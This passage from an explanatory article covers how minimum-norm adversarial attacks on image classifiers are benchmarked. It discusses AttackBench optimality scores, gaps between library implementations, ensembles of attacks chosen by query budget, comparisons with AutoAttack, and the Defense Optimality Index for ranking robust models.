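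### Scoring an attack

Ideally, we would compare a minimum-norm attack's distances with the true smallest ones, but nobody knows these for a large network. For each image, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the smallest distance that any of the tested attacks found. The resulting curve, called the attack frontier, is the lowest that the pool of attacks can produce for that model.

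Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, $A$ the area under one attack's curve up to $\varepsilon_0$, and $A^*$ the area under the frontier. The attack's optimality on that model is

$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

An attack scores 1 if it matches the frontier, and 0 if the only errors it finds up to $\varepsilon_0$ are inputs the model already misclassifies.

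Suppose the frontier for model A consists of the five distances above, so $\varepsilon_0 = 1.1$, $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 = 0.88$ and $A^* = 0.48$. Another attack finds a distance of 0.5 instead of 0.4 on the third input and matches the frontier elsewhere. Its area is 0.50, so its optimality is $0.38/0.40$, or 95 percent.

The score depends heavily on the hardest input. If the fifth distance were 5 instead of 1.1 for both the frontier and the attack, the same mistake on the third input would give an optimality of 99.3 percent. A one-point difference may therefore be important on one model and trivial on another.

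Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Each attack could use 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The benchmark recorded the smallest successful perturbation each attack found, even if the attack later returned a worse one. A fixed-budget attack had to divide its passes among ten budgets. The search doubled or halved the budget until it had bracketed the smallest one that worked, then narrowed the range.

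The table gives the leading attacks, with their mean optimality on CIFAR-10.

| Norm | First on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | First on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN |
| L-infinity | targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | targeted APGD |

DDN was therefore among the best single L2 attacks six years after its publication, although on CIFAR-10 it only tied with APGD. It was also faster on one CIFAR-10 model, taking 278 seconds compared with 709 for the original version of APGD. FMN came fifth under L2, with 90.8 percent, and averaged about 90 percent under L-infinity, well below APGD.

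The averages hide large differences between models. These are the L2 scores on the five CIFAR-10 models.

| Model | DDN | APGD | FMN | ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 98.9% |
| Certified defence | 88.7% | 81.1% | 85.2% | 82.8% |
| Trained to resist unseen attacks | 97.9% | 96.6% | 93.7% | 62.5% |
| Masked gradients | 83.2% | 92.8% | 81.2% | 37.6% |
| Adversarially trained with extra data | 96.6% | 96.0% | 96.4% | 98.4% |

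ALMA beat DDN on two models and did far worse on two others. With so few models, replacing one could easily change whether DDN or APGD ranks higher.

Some of the benchmark's researchers also helped develop DDN, FMN and σ-zero. They released the code, and other groups' attacks ranked first under L1 and L-infinity. Still, an independent team might have chosen different models or limits.

### One attack, several programs

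Two programs with the same name may not perform the same attack. The Foolbox library's L2 version of FMN averaged 54 percent on the CIFAR-10 models, while the original code averaged 89 percent. Under L1 and L-infinity, the two versions scored the same on every model, so the problem seems to be in the L2 code.

Versions of DDN also score differently. In Adversarial Library, which Rony maintains with a colleague, ordinary DDN averaged 88.5 percent on CIFAR-10. A variant called DDN-NQ, which presumably skips the rounding to 8-bit values (NQ for "no quantisation"), averaged 92.9 percent, the same as Foolbox's DDN. On the model trained to resist unseen attacks, DDN scored 82.4 percent and DDN-NQ scored 98.0 percent. An evaluator who doesn't need a stored image has a good reason to turn the rounding off.

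Some gaps between implementations of the same attack come from default settings. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 percent in its original version and about 26 percent in the ART library. ART restarts the attack five times at each budget, so it runs out of queries before trying smaller budgets. On ImageNet under L2, the original APGD scored 36.2 percent with the cross-entropy loss, while Adversarial Library's version scored 95.9 percent with the DLR loss.

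The lowest scores in the benchmark should be treated with some caution. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, one library's L2 version of APGD made a single forward pass, computed no gradients and succeeded on 5.2 percent of images. Its listed optimality is 66.2 percent, but the formula should give a value close to zero. This anomaly probably doesn't affect the leading attacks, because they succeeded on nearly every image.

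### Choosing an ensemble

No single attack matched the frontier on every model, which suggests combining attacks. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed a way to choose which ones to combine and how long to run each. They used 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model. They selected the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on the other 13.

Their pool contained DDN, FMN, ALMA, σ-zero, APGD-min, PDPGD and PDGD, a related L2 attack from the same paper as PDPGD. Each run could take up to 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, where each forward or backward pass counts as one query. The pool also included targeted runs and, for every attack except DDN and ALMA, random restarts.

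The selection starts with no attacks. At each step, it gives one run more queries, in a multiple of 100, choosing the increase that adds the most mean optimality per extra query. It stops when the budget is used up or no increase improves mean optimality. The researchers saved the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and extend it later. The table gives the allocations at 12,000 queries, including restarts and targeted runs.

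| Norm | Queries per attack |
|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 8,500; PDPGD 3,200; FMN 300 |
| L1 | APGD-min 9,000; PDPGD 2,700; FMN 300 |
| L2 | PDGD 6,100; ALMA 3,000; APGD-min 2,900 |
| L-infinity | APGD-min 7,500; PDPGD 3,500; FMN 1,000 |

The ensembles worked about as well on the 13 new models as on the 17 used for selection. Mean optimality differed by less than 0.4 points for every norm and query limit.

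### Why the L2 ensembles leave out DDN

DDN was in the pool, but none of the three L2 ensembles uses it. The selection depends on how much an attack adds to those already chosen, which may be very different from how well it works alone.

Suppose three attacks run on the same three images. The first finds distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the second 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, and the third 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7. Once the first attack is in the ensemble, adding the second improves nothing, while adding the third reduces the distance for the last image from 0.9 to 0.7. The selection therefore adds the third attack and leaves out the second, even though the third is the weakest by mean distance.

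The L2 ensembles leave out DDN because it added little to PDGD, ALMA and APGD-min on these 17 models for the queries it would have used. FMN and PDPGD are also missing. Scionis and colleagues took DDN from Adversarial Library with default settings, which may have put it at a disadvantage. If those settings rounded to 8-bit values, the pool contained the weaker of the two versions that Cinà and colleagues had measured. DDN is still a reasonable choice for an evaluator who wants one fast L2 attack.

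### Comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues compared the ensembles with AutoAttack by optimality over the whole curve and by accuracy at AutoAttack's reference budgets. The table shows on how many of the 13 held-out models the ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

| Comparison | Norm | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole curve | L1 | 8 | 12 | 13 |
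| Whole curve | L2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Whole curve | L-infinity | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reference budget | L1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Reference budget | L2 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Reference budget | L-infinity | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The L2 result is the most convincing. The smallest ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on every held-out model at the reference budget, although AutoAttack used up to about 7,000 queries per image. At 12,000 queries, accuracy under the ensemble was on average 1.5 points lower than under AutoAttack. On one ImageNet model, accuracy was 20.3 percent under AutoAttack and 15.5 percent under the ensemble.

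The L1 ensembles needed more computation to outperform AutoAttack. AutoAttack never averaged more than 3,682 queries per image on the held-out models under L1, because it stops attacking an image once it finds an error. With 4,000 queries, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on only two models.

Under L-infinity, AutoAttack was usually stronger at its own budget, beating the 12,000-query ensemble by 0.2 points on average. Attacks that spread their effort across all budgets can be expected to be weaker at a single budget, though the difference here is small. Over the whole curve, the same ensemble was at least as good as AutoAttack on ten of the 13 models.

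The whole-curve comparison favours the ensembles in two ways. First, the researchers chose the ensembles to maximise optimality, the index the comparison uses. Second, AutoAttack gives no distances, so they ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Wherever the true curve is below those lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. Neither problem affects the comparison at the reference budgets.

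### Rankings when the budget moves

Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank the models at ten budgets per norm. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking between budgets. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places.

Many of the changes in the L-infinity ranking probably happen below the reference budget, where ordinary accuracy has more influence on how models rank. The researchers found only one pair of models whose L-infinity curves crossed above that budget. The usual L-infinity budgets may therefore be a fair guide to how models compare at larger budgets, even if they are a poor guide at smaller ones.

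The paper proposes the Defense Optimality Index to rank models without picking a budget. For each image, the attack ensemble measures each model's distance to the nearest error found, and the largest of these distances across models goes into a curve called the defense frontier. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier. Each area is a mean distance, so the index ranks models by their mean distance to the nearest error found.

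In the five-input example, the largest distances are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.1, with a mean of 0.62. Model A's index is $0.48/0.62$, or 77 percent, and B's is $0.50/0.62$, or 81 percent.

The index removes the choice of a single budget but introduces a choice of weighting, because it counts every budget equally up to the largest distance on the defense frontier. This can hide which model is better at a particular budget. On CIFAR-10, at an L2 budget of 0.5, a model by Wang and colleagues kept 70.3 percent accuracy under the 12,000-query ensemble, while the MSD-trained model of Maini and colleagues kept 58.9 percent. The first model is clearly the better choice for a threat model with that budget. Yet the MSD-trained model has the higher index, 60.4 percent compared with 59.5, because it is more accurate at larger budgets, where the perturbations are more likely to change what people see.

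Changing the norm has an even larger effect. One CIFAR-10 model by Gowal and colleagues ranks first of 20 under L-infinity and 16th under L2.

### How far the frontier is from the truth

Optimality measures an attack relative to the other attacks in the pool. The frontier, like any accuracy under attack, is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If a new attack finds smaller perturbations, the frontier falls, and the optimality of the existing attacks can fall even though they still find the same perturbations.

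This also limits a shortcut that Scionis and colleagues suggest. If a new model's curve at 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve at 12,000, an evaluator can reject the new model without running the larger ensemble on it, because more queries can only lower its curve. But the established model's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack could lower it enough to reverse the order, so the rejection holds only for the attacks in the ensemble.

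The pool contains only attacks that use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't reliably evaluate models whose gradients are misleading. AutoAttack has some protection because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. This limitation matters for the L0 results because two of the CIFAR-10 models are sparse-trained networks that appear to be sAT and sTRADES, and gradients on these networks tend to point to the wrong pixels. The L0 ensemble still scored about 98 percent optimality on both, and the one that appears to be sTRADES ranked first of all 20 models.

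In the earlier tests at 20 pixels, random search fooled each network on far more images than σ-zero did. Those tests measured L0 in pixels and σ-zero measures it in colour values, so the results don't carry over directly. But an ensemble of gradient-based attacks can come within 2 percent of its own frontier and still miss many adversarial examples that random search would find. The L0 ranking should stay provisional until someone adds random search to the ensemble.
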